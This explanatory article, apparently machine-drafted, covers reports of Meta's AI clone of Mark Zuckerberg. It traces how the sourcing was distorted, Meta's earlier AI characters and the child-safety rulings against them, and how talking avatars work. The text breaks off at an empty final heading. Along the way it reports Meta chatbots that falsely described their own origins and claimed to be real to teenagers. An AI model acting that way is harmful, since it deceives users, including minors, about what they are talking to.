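# The reported AI clone of Mark Zuckerberg at Meta

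## What did the April 2026 reports say?

On 13 April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta, the American company that runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was building an artificial intelligence (AI) version of its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It would talk with employees in his place, and Zuckerberg was helping to train and test it. Hannah Murphy wrote the article, with additional reporting by Cristina Criddle. The Irish Times also published the full text, under the title *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff*. Murphy called the project a "Zuckerberg AI character", and other outlets soon called it a "clone".

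Almost everything journalists have written about the clone since then is based on this one article. Meta has published no design for it, and Murphy's sources were anonymous. Outsiders' knowledge of the clone therefore depends a good deal on Murphy's exact wording and on how many sources supported each statement.

### The company and the vocabulary

Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004 as a student at Harvard, later bought Instagram, WhatsApp and the headset maker Oculus, and renamed the parent company Meta in 2021. At the time of Murphy's article, Meta was worth about $1.6 trillion. It had about 79,000 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). A chief executive can talk with only a small fraction of that many people, and the clone would fill that gap.

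Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), formed in 2025, builds Meta's most advanced AI. Zuckerberg says its aim is "personal superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works for each individual. Its models are released under the direction of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). MSL released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, five days before the article about the clone. It was the labs' first model since Zuckerberg spent billions overhauling Meta's AI work (Field, 2026, *Meta is reentering the AI race with a new model*). Meta's shares rose 7 per cent on the day of the release.

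Muse Spark is a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text and produces replies word by word. An AI character is a chatbot with a fixed personality, and sometimes a face and a voice. Its makers can invent the personality or copy it from a real person. In 2023, Meta copied the personality of the rapper Snoop Dogg, who let the company use his voice and likeness.

An avatar is only the visible figure, and a live person may be speaking through it, as with the "holograms" for Meta's VR glasses. Pero (2026) tried these in September and, in *Meta’s Unnerving Holograms Might Just Break Your Brain*, compared them with the lifelike figures that Apple's Vision Pro headset uses for 3D video calls. If Zuckerberg called an employee by hologram, the employee would see a digital figure and hear Zuckerberg's own words. With the clone, a model would compose the words, and Zuckerberg might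 never learn that the conversation had taken place.

An agent takes actions towards a goal, such as searching files or sending email, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. Muse, the consumer agent that Meta launched in September 2026, does such work on a virtual machine (a computer that exists only in software) in Meta's cloud, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Murphy described the clone as a character to talk to. The article uses the word "agent" for a separate project, a "CEO agent" that retrieves information for Zuckerberg himself.

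### Claim by claim

Murphy was careful to attach a number of people to most of the claims, and the numbers differ widely.

| What Murphy reported | Whom Murphy cited |
|---|---|
| Meta is developing photorealistic, AI-powered 3D characters that people can talk to in real time | Four people |
| Meta recently began to give priority to a Zuckerberg character | Three of those four |
| Zuckerberg takes part in training and testing it; it could offer employees conversation and feedback | One person |
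| The training material is his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on strategy; the purpose is that employees might feel closer to the founder | The same person |
| Training will also use his image and voice | One person |
| Influencers and creators might one day get the same | The person who mentioned image and voice |
| MSL has explored a new set of characters | "People familiar with the matter", no number |
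| The project is at an early stage and separate from the CEO agent | Nobody in particular |

The basic claim is fairly well supported. Four people described the general programme, and three of them told Murphy that a Zuckerberg character had become a higher priority, so it would be surprising if nothing of the kind existed in April 2026. Meta had also bought two voice companies, PlayAI and WaveForms, the year before. It may have wanted them to help its characters speak well, though they could also have been useful for many other products.

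Murphy cites only one person for each of several other details: Zuckerberg's own part in the work, the training material, the purpose, the face and voice, and the possible extension to creators. Murphy does not indicate whether it is the same person every time, or whether this person belongs to the group of four. A single informant may have supplied every detail that made the story spread. That informant's account may be right, but there is no second account to check it against for misunderstanding or exaggeration, so a writer who repeats these details should attach "according to one person" to them.

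Murphy is also cautious about what the character will do, writing that it "could offer" conversation and feedback and that employees "might feel more connected" to Zuckerberg. Murphy describes the project as "at an early stage", and the article doesn't describe any employee who has used it.

The Financial Times wrote that the character "is being trained" on Zuckerberg's manner and statements but "will be trained" on his image and voice. Read literally, this means that in April the engineers were working on what the character would say and how it would phrase it, and had not yet trained it on his face and voice. The tenses are weak evidence, since editors adjust them. FT中文网, the newspaper's Chinese site, ran the same article under the same title with "was being trained" instead of "is being trained". But both versions put the image and voice in the future, so a photorealistic Zuckerberg that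 moves and talks may not have existed when the article was published. Murphy's four sources on the wider programme also said such figures were difficult to scale up, because realism without a lag takes a great deal of computing power.

Zuckerberg's "recent thinking on company strategies" is the most consequential item in the training material, and the vaguest. Any employee can look up his public statements, but a chatbot trained on his current thinking might tell a product team something new, which is presumably why anyone at Meta would ask it. Murphy's source did not describe how this thinking reaches the engineers. It could be through memos, recorded sessions with Zuckerberg, or his corrections to draft replies.

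The statement that Zuckerberg is "personally involved in training and testing" the clone implies less than many readers took from it. He could be involved by sitting in front of cameras for an afternoon, or by telling engineers that a certain answer does not sound like him, and neither would make him the head of the project. Murphy uses the verb "oversees" for Meta's AI push as a whole, so the article does not support the claim that Zuckerberg oversees the clone. The article's presentation encourages the stronger reading a little. The subheading on FT中文网 states as fact that the chief executive "is training and testing his own character", which the body text attributes to one person, and a photo caption in The Irish Times does the same with a claim about the training material.

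Citing unnamed people, Murphy writes that MSL has "explored a fresh set of characters". Murphy does not say that the Zuckerberg character is one of these or that MSL is building it, though both may well be true. "Explored" could mean anything from a finished prototype to a few weeks of discussion.

The article does not give a launch date or name the product or its underlying language model. It also does not specify how many employees would have access to the clone, or whether anything it tells them would count as an instruction. The article includes no comment from Meta on the clone, only a response about a skills exercise for product managers, which the company described as voluntary.

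### Where the retellings went further

The story spread within a day or two, and outlets added details to it, most often that the clone would replace Zuckerberg in meetings. The Verge made this claim in its headline, *Mark Zuckerberg is reportedly building an AI clone to replace him in meetings* (Roth, 2026). *Meta developing AI version of Mark Zuckerberg*, by Knobloch at the German technology site heise, also gave this as the avatar's purpose. Two weeks later, *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI clone of himself* (Jha, 2026), a guest commentary for Fortune by the head of an AI start-up, opened with a version of Zuckerberg "that can sit in meetings in his place".

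Murphy writes that the clone can "engage with employees in his stead" but never mentions it attending meetings. The article describes only Zuckerberg himself sitting in on technical reviews. An employee who asks the clone for feedback can ignore its opinion, but if it took the decision-maker's place in a meeting, the other attendees would need to know whether its agreement counted. Someone may intend the clone for meetings one day, but none of Murphy's sources is on record saying so.

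The reported list of training material grew too. *'AI Zuckerberg' Is Coming* (Lee, 2026), in the Korean newspaper Financial News, listed past remarks, public interviews and "internal messages", while Murphy listed public statements and recent thinking on strategy. Recent thinking could plausibly get into a model through internal messages, but that is a guess, and it matters because the people who received those messages may not have expected a chatbot to learn from them. Lee also gave the aim as automating communication with employees, whereas the original article described a feeling of connection to the founder. Lee's version makes the clone sound like a cost-saving measure.

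A third distortion concerns Zuckerberg's working week. One person told Murphy that he had been spending five to ten hours a week coding on different AI projects and sitting in on technical reviews. Particle.news' *Meta Is Reportedly Building a Photorealistic Mark Zuckerberg AI for Internal Use* changed this to five to ten hours of "training and testing AI characters". The Nigerian trade publication Marketing Edge wrote that he spent the hours on various AI projects "including training digital replicas of himself". Roth avoided the mistake by writing that the hours went to Meta's "other AI projects", but this is slightly firmer than the original, since "different AI projects" may simply mean "various" projects, which could include the clone. Murphy gives no figure for the time Zuckerberg spends on the clone, so the article does not support the claim that he trains it for five to ten hours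 a week.

The Next Web's retelling made the story look much better sourced than it was in the Financial Times. It credited four people with the account of the clone, although the four had described the general work on 3D characters, and it named MSL as the developer. It also put the line about employees feeling more connected in quotation marks, as "the words of one person familiar with the project". That line is Murphy's paraphrase, and the original doesn't quote any source directly on the clone.

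Other outlets merged the clone with the CEO agent. The Vietnamese site index.vn described a single system that fetches information about Meta's operations and also reproduces Zuckerberg's appearance and style. Murphy had distinguished the two in a sentence that Computing's *Meta developing AI version of Mark Zuckerberg for employee interactions* and several other articles kept. Computing's article did overstate Zuckerberg's role, describing him as "closely involved in developing the tool" rather than helping to train and test it. The distinction matters because the agent gives Zuckerberg information, while the clone would present a version of him to staff.

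Some reports made cruder errors. The opening line of ARY News' *Mark Zuckerberg creates AI clone of himself to interact with Meta staff* (2026) says Zuckerberg has already made the clone. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Meta is building an AI Mark Zuckerberg* adds that employees "will have to talk to it", but Murphy reported no such obligation. At Mother Jones, Nguyen (2026) added in passing that the clone would let Zuckerberg "watch over" all his employees. This was more a jibe than a report, and the original does not mention surveillance in relation to the clone. *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?*, by Carr at Henley Business School, assumes that Meta itself reported the project. This last error is easy to miss and probably the most damaging, since it presents an anonymous account as a corporate announcement.

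The possible extension to creators has been repeated more accurately, though with slightly more certainty than in the original report. Murphy's source said that if the experiment succeeds, influencers and creators "might one day" be able to do the same. Roth kept the "if" but dropped "one day", writing that Meta "may start allowing" such avatars, which makes the step sound more imminent. The article gives no schedule and doesn't support claims of a firm plan for creators. Creators could already make chatbot versions of themselves through Meta's AI Studio, so the new part would be the lifelike moving figure.

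None of these retellings cites its own source for the clone, so the number of outlets that carried the story is not evidence that its details are right.

### Has Meta confirmed it since?

In April, Particle.news noted that Meta had not confirmed the effort or announced its features or a launch date. As of 5 December 2026, that has not changed, and there is no public report that Meta has launched the clone, or that Meta or Zuckerberg has confirmed it, denied it or shown it to anyone outside the company.

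Zuckerberg has had chances to discuss the clone in interviews. On 23 June, Noah Callahan-Bever interviewed him before a live audience in New York for Complex's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI's Job Impact, Government Regulation* (2026). The eight questions in its published list deal mostly with Meta's new glasses, along with personal superintelligence and the dangers of AI, and none is about the clone. When the Muse agent came out on 8 September, Alex Heath interviewed Zuckerberg at Meta's headquarters for a podcast. The written account, Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, describes how he uses AI to organise baking projects with his daughter and has Muse criticise his martial arts training. It does not mention a digital double that answers his employees, though one would have fitted well there. Later that month, Stern's introduction to *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*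 (2026), a long conversation about glasses, trust and whether AI companies should slow down, did not mention the clone either.

Meanwhile, Meta has released a feature that resembles the reported clone in form. At the Connect conference in September, Zuckerberg said his team had trained a new real-time model to animate Muse while it talks, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *能和Muse打视频电话了！网友整活，自建动态虚拟形象、让AI角色扮演* (2026). The feature reached American users on 6 November. *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that they could choose among hundreds of voices and that the avatar's expression changes with the conversation. According to Meta's own figures, reported in IT之家's *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* (2026), the first sound and picture arrive about 870 milliseconds after the user stops speaking.

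Meta now offers an AI figure that talks and moves in real time as an ordinary product, at least in the United States. The default avatar is a cartoon named "Jolly", not Zuckerberg, and users can swap it for a person, an animal or some other character. The nearest thing to an artificial boss that Meta has shown in public came from Wang. According to 智东西, he had his Muse play a manager, shown as a white puppy in a green coat, who called him in over the number of memes he had posted. The manager asked whether he had been posting during working hours and advised him to use a disclaimer.

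Meta's silence about the clone is hard to interpret, because a tool for employees needs no public launch and a company has little reason to deny a story that makes its technology look good. Meta may have the clone in limited use, may have given Muse priority for engineers and computing power, or may have dropped the clone in the spring.

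## What became of Meta's earlier AI characters?

Meta first put real people's faces on chatbots in September 2023, two and a half years before the Financial Times article. It dropped those bots within a year and replaced them with AI Studio, a tool for making characters. Nobody has been able to make a new character with AI Studio since August 2026.

### The celebrity chatbots

Meta launched 28 characters at its Connect conference on 27 September 2023, alongside a general assistant called Meta AI. *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) lists 14 celebrities and online personalities who would "play and embody" some of the characters. All of them had licensed their likenesses, according to The Next Web.

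The American football star Tom Brady was the face of Bru, a wisecracking sports debater. Paris Hilton played a detective named Amber, and Snoop Dogg played a Dungeon Master who ran adventure games. Users saw a famous face but talked to a largely invented character, so Meta did not have to work out what Brady himself would say. The Zuckerberg clone is a harder job because its training material reportedly includes his actual thinking.

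Users typed to the characters in Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger. *Mark Zuckerberg just launched Meta's plan to catch up on AI* (Oreskovic, 2023) describes how the characters replied in text while the face on screen laughed or rolled its eyes. Zuckerberg promised spoken replies within a year and played a role-playing game with the Snoop Dogg character on stage. Most of the characters knew little about anything after 2022. Bru was one of the two exceptions, presumably because a sports debater needs to know about recent games.

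Problems appeared within a week. Sternlicht (2023) tested several of the bots for Fortune and found that they often failed to acknowledge the stars' sponsorship deals, and that some disparaged products the stars were paid to promote. The licences to use the stars' faces had not settled what the bots could say about sponsors.

In the summer of 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had scrapped the celebrity bots. Siegler's *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots* quotes a passage of that report saying that none had built up a particularly big following. Meta did not give this as its reason. According to Futurism, a spokesperson said the company had learned a lot from the bots and called AI Studio an "evolution" of them. For a while users could still chat with the characters, but AI-generated profile pictures had replaced the celebrities' faces.

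Weak demand is the most likely explanation, though it is unclear what people disliked. They may have wanted the real Brady's opinions rather than Bru's, or they may not have wanted a chatbot among their messages at all. Meta was still interested in celebrities. *Meta bids millions for celebrity voices in AI race* (Shaw, 2024) reported on 2 August 2024 that the company was offering Hollywood stars millions of dollars to record their voices for AI projects.

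### AI Studio and creator AIs

Meta opened AI Studio in the United States on 29 July 2024. In the launch post, Meta (2024) described two uses. Anyone could create a character by choosing its name, personality, tone and picture, and then keep it private or share it. Instagram creators could also set up an AI "as an extension of themselves" to answer common questions from fans.

To make a creator AI, the creator opened the professional dashboard in the Instagram app and chose which of their material it should learn from. *How to Create a Custom AI on Instagram with Meta AI Studio*, a guide from the software vendor Inro, lists posts, short videos, comments, current and archived Stories, broadcast channels and Threads posts, each of which the creator can switch on or off. The creator could then add facts about themselves, name topics to avoid and supply links for the AI to share.

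Creators also decided whether automatic replies were on and who received them, and Meta labelled the replies as coming from an AI. But Meta doesn't describe any step where the creator approves a reply before a fan reads it. That is tolerable when a fan asks which camera a creator uses, but it would be less so when an employee asks a chief executive's AI about a product decision.

The 2023 characters had a real person's moving face but did not draw on that person's own words. Creator AIs drew on the person's words, but they answered in text and had no moving face. The reported clone would combine the words with a moving face.

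### What went wrong in 2025

Characters that Meta itself had invented drew complaints at the start of the year. GZERO Media described two of them. "Liv", presented as a Black mother of two, told a Washington Post columnist in writing that none of her creators was Black. "Grandpa Brian" told a CNN reporter that Meta had based him on interviews with retirees at a New York charity, but the charity did not exist. Meta replied that the characters' accounts were more than a year old.

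Grandpa Brian's answer shows that a language model can give a fluent but false account of how its makers built it. An employee who asked the clone whether Zuckerberg had approved an answer therefore could not rely on the reply.

The more serious complaints concerned sex and children. The Financial Times article, as carried by The Irish Times, mentions reports that users were making overtly sexual characters with AI Studio. Meta could blame the public for misusing the tool, but not for its own internal rules, which leaked that summer. On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and ten other companies about harm to children. *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* (Cole, 2025) reported that their letter quoted a Meta policy that made it acceptable to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. The attorneys general relied on reporting by Reuters and The Wall Street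 Journal.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, examined how Meta's AI companions behaved in practice and rated them unsafe for under-18s. It found that the safety systems failed when teenagers were most vulnerable. It also found that the chatbots regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real, which limits how much an AI label on their replies can help.

Bots that imitated celebrities without their consent also caused a dispute, though it is less well documented. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, described an intense backlash over the likenesses and said Meta then tightened AI Studio's moderation rules. In 2023 Meta had promised that any creator's AI would have to be "sanctioned" by the creator. The set-up for creator AIs kept to this because it started from the creator's own account, but anyone could type a famous name into the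 tool for inventing characters.

Meta answered the criticism in stages. Instagram had already begun to block minors from AI Studio, 404 Media reported. After the leak, Meta promised to make its chatbots avoid sexual conversations with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. In October, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to block individual characters or turn off one-to-one chats with all of them. They added that teenagers could already access only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Parents would see the topics their children discussed but not the full chats, and they could not turn off the Meta AI assistant, Fortune (2025) noted.

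### The limits on teenagers since January 2026

On 23 January 2026, before those controls had arrived, Meta announced that teenagers everywhere would lose access to the characters in the coming weeks. The change also applied to people who gave an adult's birthday but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. Meta said the change was temporary and that it was building a new version of the characters. A spokesperson told The Verge that the new version was for adults as well as teenagers, and that Meta did not want to build the parental controls twice.

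Meta's lawyers may also have influenced the decision. The Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general were investigating Meta and other chatbot companies, and a child-safety trial in New Mexico was due to start within days. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about the chatbots out of the trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). But the engineering explanation was probably at least partly true, because Meta later moved the old characters to new models and closed the tool that made them.

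Meta has not announced when the pause will end. The latest update to Mosseri and Wang's post, from April 2026, is about film ratings and does not mention teenagers getting the characters back. Parents who supervise an account can now see up to ten topics that their teenager raised with Meta AI in the past week, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

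In March the trial jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. A judge then heard the state's claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. The *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, dated 6 August, orders Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and bars adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. The judge noted that Meta had "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as instructed, and held that misuse was to be expected.

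The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, PBS reported. Later in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a settlement with 51 other attorneys general, which still needed a court's approval. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, welcomed the settlement but regretted that it lacked his state's direct ban on romantic chatbot interactions with minors (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

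On 10 August, four days after the New Mexico judgment, Meta added a notice to its launch post for AI Studio. People could no longer create or edit characters, because the company was concentrating on "the next generation of experiences powered by Muse Spark". Existing characters and chats would stay active on newer models. The notice does not mention creator AIs separately, so it is unclear whether a creator can still set one up.

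### Why Meta kept investing

The only reported account of Zuckerberg's motive is about the 2023 characters. Several people told the Financial Times that Meta developed them as he noted the success of Character.AI, a start-up whose companion chatbots were especially popular with younger users. But Meta has since shut younger users out of its AI characters, and families have sued Character.AI over harm to children.

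Meta's own posts suggest two reasons why it carried on after the celebrity bots failed. First, popular creators receive more messages than they can answer, and an AI that replies for them keeps fans talking inside Meta's apps. Second, Meta had wanted lifelike figures from the start. In its 2023 announcement, it looked forward to AIs with "an even greater level of realism, embodiment, and connectedness", which the technology of the time could not deliver. People at Meta may have seen the text bots as an early version of the idea rather than a test of it.

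### Could creators get clones too?

Meta does not appear to have released a photorealistic character of any creator since April, when one person told the Financial Times that this might happen one day. In August the company began rolling out a Creator Studio app for Facebook, but MediaPost's *Facebook Begins Rollout Of AI-Powered Creator Studio* (2026) described the app's AI as an assistant that gives creators recommendations. Axios likewise described the avatars in Muse as a way for users to customise their own agents, not as doubles of creators for fans to talk to.

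A trial among Meta's staff would be a good way to answer the engineering questions, such as how much computing power an hour of realistic conversation takes and how much delay people put up with. Zuckerberg could point out wrong answers, and colleagues who know him could spot a poor imitation faster than most fans could. Meta would also see whether people came back after the first week.

Meta's 2023 bots attracted few followers, even though they had the faces of some of the most famous people in the world. Heavy use of the Zuckerberg clone inside Meta would not show that public demand has grown since then, because employees have a professional reason to ask what the chief executive thinks, whereas fans talk to a celebrity bot out of affection or curiosity.

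The effort behind the clone is also unusual. Zuckerberg can call on Meta's engineers for as long as he likes, while creators using AI Studio had a list of sources to switch on and off. If a convincing clone takes specialists months to tune, Meta will have learned little about serving thousands of creators who have only an afternoon to spare. Many creators also depend on sponsors and could lose money if their AI version criticized a sponsor's product. The trial would barely test that risk.

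Meta would also learn little about safety from the trial. Its employees are adults who use the clone under their own names, and few will attempt sexual role-play with it on a company system. Members of the public attempted such role-play with the earlier characters, and a New Mexico judge has ruled that Meta should have expected it.

Zuckerberg has agreed to be copied and Meta knows who he is, but users of a public product may upload someone else's face without permission. Meta ran into trouble over consent in July 2026, when it launched an image generator called Muse Image. Anyone who knew the username of a public Instagram account could make pictures of its owner, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026). Meta did not notify the owners, who had to opt out to prevent it. Meta withdrew the feature after three days of criticism, The Straits Times' *Meta scraps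 AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) reports. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told The Next Web that it was unwise to encourage digital replicas of people who had not agreed to them.

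## How would an AI version of a person work?

Meta has not published a design for the clone, so the best guide to how it might work is how engineers usually build talking avatars. Most are chains of separate programs. If an employee asked the clone, "Should we delay our launch until the next model is ready?", one program would turn the speech into text. A language model would then write a reply in Zuckerberg's manner, a speech program would read it aloud in a copy of his voice, and an animation program would move the clone's face in time with the sound.

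These programs need not come from the same maker. *AVTR-1* (2026) presents an open set of tools for live avatars that adds only the matching face, while an outside "voice agent" interprets the user's speech and produces the spoken reply. *EchoAvatar* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with a voice agent from the company ElevenLabs, a server that computes the movements and a separate program that draws the figure. In systems like these, the face has no influence on what the figure says, so a convincing picture of Zuckerberg would not be evidence that the answers resembled his.

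### Hearing the question

The speech recogniser is a model trained on many hours of recorded speech and matching transcripts. It produces text while the employee is still talking and revises earlier words as later ones make them clearer. Meta's internal code names are likely to cause errors because they rarely occur in general recordings. If the recogniser transcribes a project's name as an ordinary word, the language model will fluently answer the wrong question. Engineers can reduce these errors by giving the recogniser a list of names. Transcripts also leave out tone of voice, so the language model can mistake a sarcastic "great plan" for praise.

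The system also has to detect when the employee has finished speaking. Waiting for half a second of silence delays every reply by at least that long, but a much shorter wait will interrupt people who pause to think. Some systems therefore use wording and intonation, as well as silence, to predict whether the person will continue.

Newer designs merge some of the stages. Muse Realtime Voice, the speech model behind the Muse agent's calls, generates the words and their delivery together, IT之家 reported. Merging saves the time separate programs take to pass work to each other, and a model that takes in sound directly can respond to sarcasm. But a chain with written text in the middle has an advantage for a chief executive's clone, because software can check the text for things like unannounced financial results before the voice speaks it.

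### Three ways to make a model answer as one person

Without special preparation, a language model answers like a general assistant. Engineers can make it answer as Zuckerberg by giving it written instructions, retrieving his statements for it to use, or training it further on his words.

The simplest method is to give the model written instructions. Engineers put a page or more of text before every conversation, which might tell the model to speak as Zuckerberg, keep answers short and never promise anyone a promotion. Staff can read and correct the text, and changes take effect in the next conversation. But even a long description covers only a small part of what a person thinks. If an employee asks about a delayed launch and the instructions don't cover the subject, the model draws on what its general training contained about Zuckerberg, including a good deal of journalism and parody. The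 answer may then resemble his public image more than it resembles him. Models also tend to return to their default tone in long conversations.

Retrieval gives the model Zuckerberg's actual words. The engineers collect speeches, memos and meeting transcripts and cut them into passages. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the employee asks about delaying the launch, the system converts the question too, finds the closest passages and gives them to the language model along with the question. The clone can then show which statement it relied on and when he made it. If someone deletes a memo from the collection, later answers no longer draw on it.

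However, the search can return an irrelevant passage, because it picks the closest match even when nothing relevant exists. If Zuckerberg has never discussed a launch like this one, the system may find an old remark about delaying a headset, and the model may present it as his view on software. The search also has to account for who is asking, or a memo that Zuckerberg wrote for five executives could turn up in an answer to an intern.

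Further training, which engineers call fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Engineers give the model many examples of the person's own words, often arranged as questions followed by his replies, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to produce similar replies. This works well for habits that are hard to describe in instructions, such as the length of his sentences, his favourite words and the arguments he keeps coming back to. It works less well for facts and opinions, because the model learns a position without a reliable record of its date or source, and engineers can't cleanly remove one opinion later. The choice of examples also matters a lot, since a model trained mainly on earnings calls would talk to an engineer as if to an investor.

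Retrieval is the best of these methods for a strategy that changes weekly. Suppose Zuckerberg said in March that teams should launch early, then decides on Monday that they should wait for the next model. With retrieval, the clone could use the new position within minutes of someone filing a memo about it. A fine-tuned model would probably keep giving the March answer until engineers had prepared new examples, retrained it and tested the result. They could instead add Monday's decision to the written instructions, but someone would then have to maintain a growing list and remove old decisions.

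Retrieval also needs maintenance. The March statement may match the wording of the employee's question better than Monday's memo, so the search has to rank passages by date as well as by meaning, or someone has to mark the old ones as superseded. A sensible design would combine the methods, using further training for how he talks, retrieval for what he currently thinks, and instructions for the subjects the clone must avoid.

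Journalists use "training" loosely, and in the Financial Times article it could mean any of these methods. Someone at Meta who adds a new strategy memo to a searchable collection might well say the clone is being "trained" on it.

### The voice

Engineers first train a speech synthesiser on recordings of many speakers, so that it learns how written words sound. To copy one person, they can then give it a short recording of his voice. The synthesiser computes a compact numerical description of the voice, including its pitch and accent, and uses it to generate speech. With several hours of recordings and transcripts, engineers can also train the synthesiser further on that person, so that it reproduces more of his rhythm, such as where he pauses and which words he stresses.

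Zuckerberg has given interviews and speeches for two decades, so Meta has plenty of recordings of his voice. It may still want studio recordings, because public appearances cover a narrow range of moods. A voice model trained only on keynotes may sound like a product launch even when giving feedback on a spreadsheet.

To save time, the synthesiser usually starts speaking as soon as the language model has written the first few words. It sometimes stresses the wrong word because the model has not yet written the rest of the sentence.

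PlayAI and WaveForms, the voice companies that Meta bought in 2025, both worked on these problems. *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices* (Shibu, 2025) described PlayAI as a voice-cloning start-up with 35 employees. Bloomberg's *Meta acquires voice AI startup PlayAI, continuing to add talent* (2025) quoted an internal memo that praised PlayAI's natural voices and its "platform for easy voice creation". The memo listed AI characters first among the projects that the purchase would serve, ahead of the Meta AI assistant and wearable devices. Meta was therefore considering voices for its characters nine months before the Financial Times article, though the memo doesn't show that Meta was already planning to copy Zuckerberg's voice.

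The Information, citing one person with direct knowledge, reported that the start-up WaveForms was developing AI that could understand emotion and mimic it in audio. WaveForms had raised $40 million in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires audio AI startup WaveForms*. This kind of technology would be useful for a clone that gives feedback on projects, since employees would find a cheerful tone strange in a rejection. Meta has not disclosed whether the clone uses technology from either company.

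### The face

Some animation programs need very little material. *LeapTalk* (2026) describes one that makes a talking head from a single picture and a sound recording. The model can do this because it has learned from videos of other people how faces move during speech. But one photograph of Zuckerberg doesn't show how his face changes when he smiles or frowns, so the model has to estimate this from other people's faces. It has less to estimate if it is given a longer video in which he turns his head and changes his expression.

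A model matches lips to sound by learning which mouth shapes go with which noises. Lips close for "p", "b" and "m" and round for "oo". The model can learn these rules from videos in which the sound and the mouth match, so nobody has to write them down. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of AI video research, traces how the technique developed. An early system, Wav2Lip, changed only the area around the mouth. During training, a second model, called a "lip-sync expert", detected whether lips and sound belonged together and steered the first model towards better matches. A later system, SadTalker, predicted the expression and head position of a 3D face model. VLOGGER added the upper body and hand gestures, again from one picture.

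Many recent systems use diffusion, a method that starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over several passes. Each pass takes computing time, which is no problem for a film, but a live conversation needs about 25 new pictures every second. Much of the recent research is about using fewer passes, and *LeapTalk* needs only one for each short piece of video.

Another source of delay is that lips move ahead of the sound. When people say "too", they usually round their lips for the vowel while still making the "t". An animation program therefore does better if it has a little of the upcoming audio. *AvatarForcing* (2026) calculates this "look-ahead" for its own system, which works on L blocks of video at a time, each B frames long. At 25 frames a second, the system needs (L − 1) × B ÷ 25 seconds of future audio. With four blocks of four frames, for example, it needs 0.48 seconds.

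In a video call that wait is unavoidable, because the caller has not yet said the next words. But a clone's synthesiser can produce half a second of speech in much less than half a second, so the animation program can get the coming audio almost at once.

The face also has to keep moving while the employee talks, because a figure that freezes until its turn looks broken. *AVTR-1* therefore includes listening behaviour among the qualities it compares. Meta's announcement of the Muse avatar, reproduced in WebWire's *Give Your Muse a Voice*, promised that the avatar would react while the user was speaking, to show that it was "following along". The picture must also stay stable through a long meeting, because small errors can build up until the face no longer looks like the same person. *Live Avatar* (2025) reports stable video for more than 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, but its method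 relies on the person and the background staying much the same.

### Codec Avatars and the 2026 holograms

Meta had worked on realistic faces for years before it prioritized a Zuckerberg character. It first showed its Codec Avatars, lifelike 3D figures for virtual reality named after the codecs that compress video, in 2019. One model reduces a person's expression to a short code, and another rebuilds the face from that code at the other end.

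Making one of these avatars originally required more than 100 cameras and hundreds of lights, according to the virtual reality news site UploadVR. Meta later used that equipment only to train a "universal model" of human heads, so a new person needed only a selfie video of them rotating their head and, for full quality, about an hour of processing on a high-end server. An hour of processing is trivial for a clone of one chief executive, but it would be expensive to provide for millions of creators.

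The holograms Meta demonstrated in September 2026 use a different method. *Hologram* (Heaney, 2026) explains that the first version will not be a true three-dimensional Codec Avatar. To make one for the Ray-Ban Display glasses, the user holds up a phone, turns their head, smiles and then answers open-ended questions while the phone records their expressions. The hologram is ready a few minutes later, in whatever clothes the user had on. During a WhatsApp call, the glasses send the user's voice to Meta's servers, where a diffusion model turns it into flat video of the user talking. The glasses have no view of the wearer's face, so the model generates every expression from the sound.

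Heaney called a Meta employee's hologram "entirely plausible" and at first took it for ordinary video from a phone. He could see small flaws in his own. Pero also found a stranger's hologram convincing but thought his own had too wide a stare and a smile that wasn't quite right. A full-body version for Meta's VR glasses, due in spring 2027, also uses the headset's sensors to follow the wearer's movements. In Pero's demonstration, it looked slightly low in resolution and too bright for the room, and it became less convincing when he moved around.

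A live person controls each of these holograms, whereas a model would control the clone, but the two could share much of their technology. The model for the Ray-Ban glasses needs only a stream of speech, so Meta could in principle give it synthetic speech instead of a caller's voice and have most of the visual half of a clone. There is no report that Meta has done this. Flat video also doesn't match the "3D characters" in the Financial Times article, which sound more like Codec Avatars, though an employee would have trouble telling the difference on a laptop.

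### How long would an employee wait?

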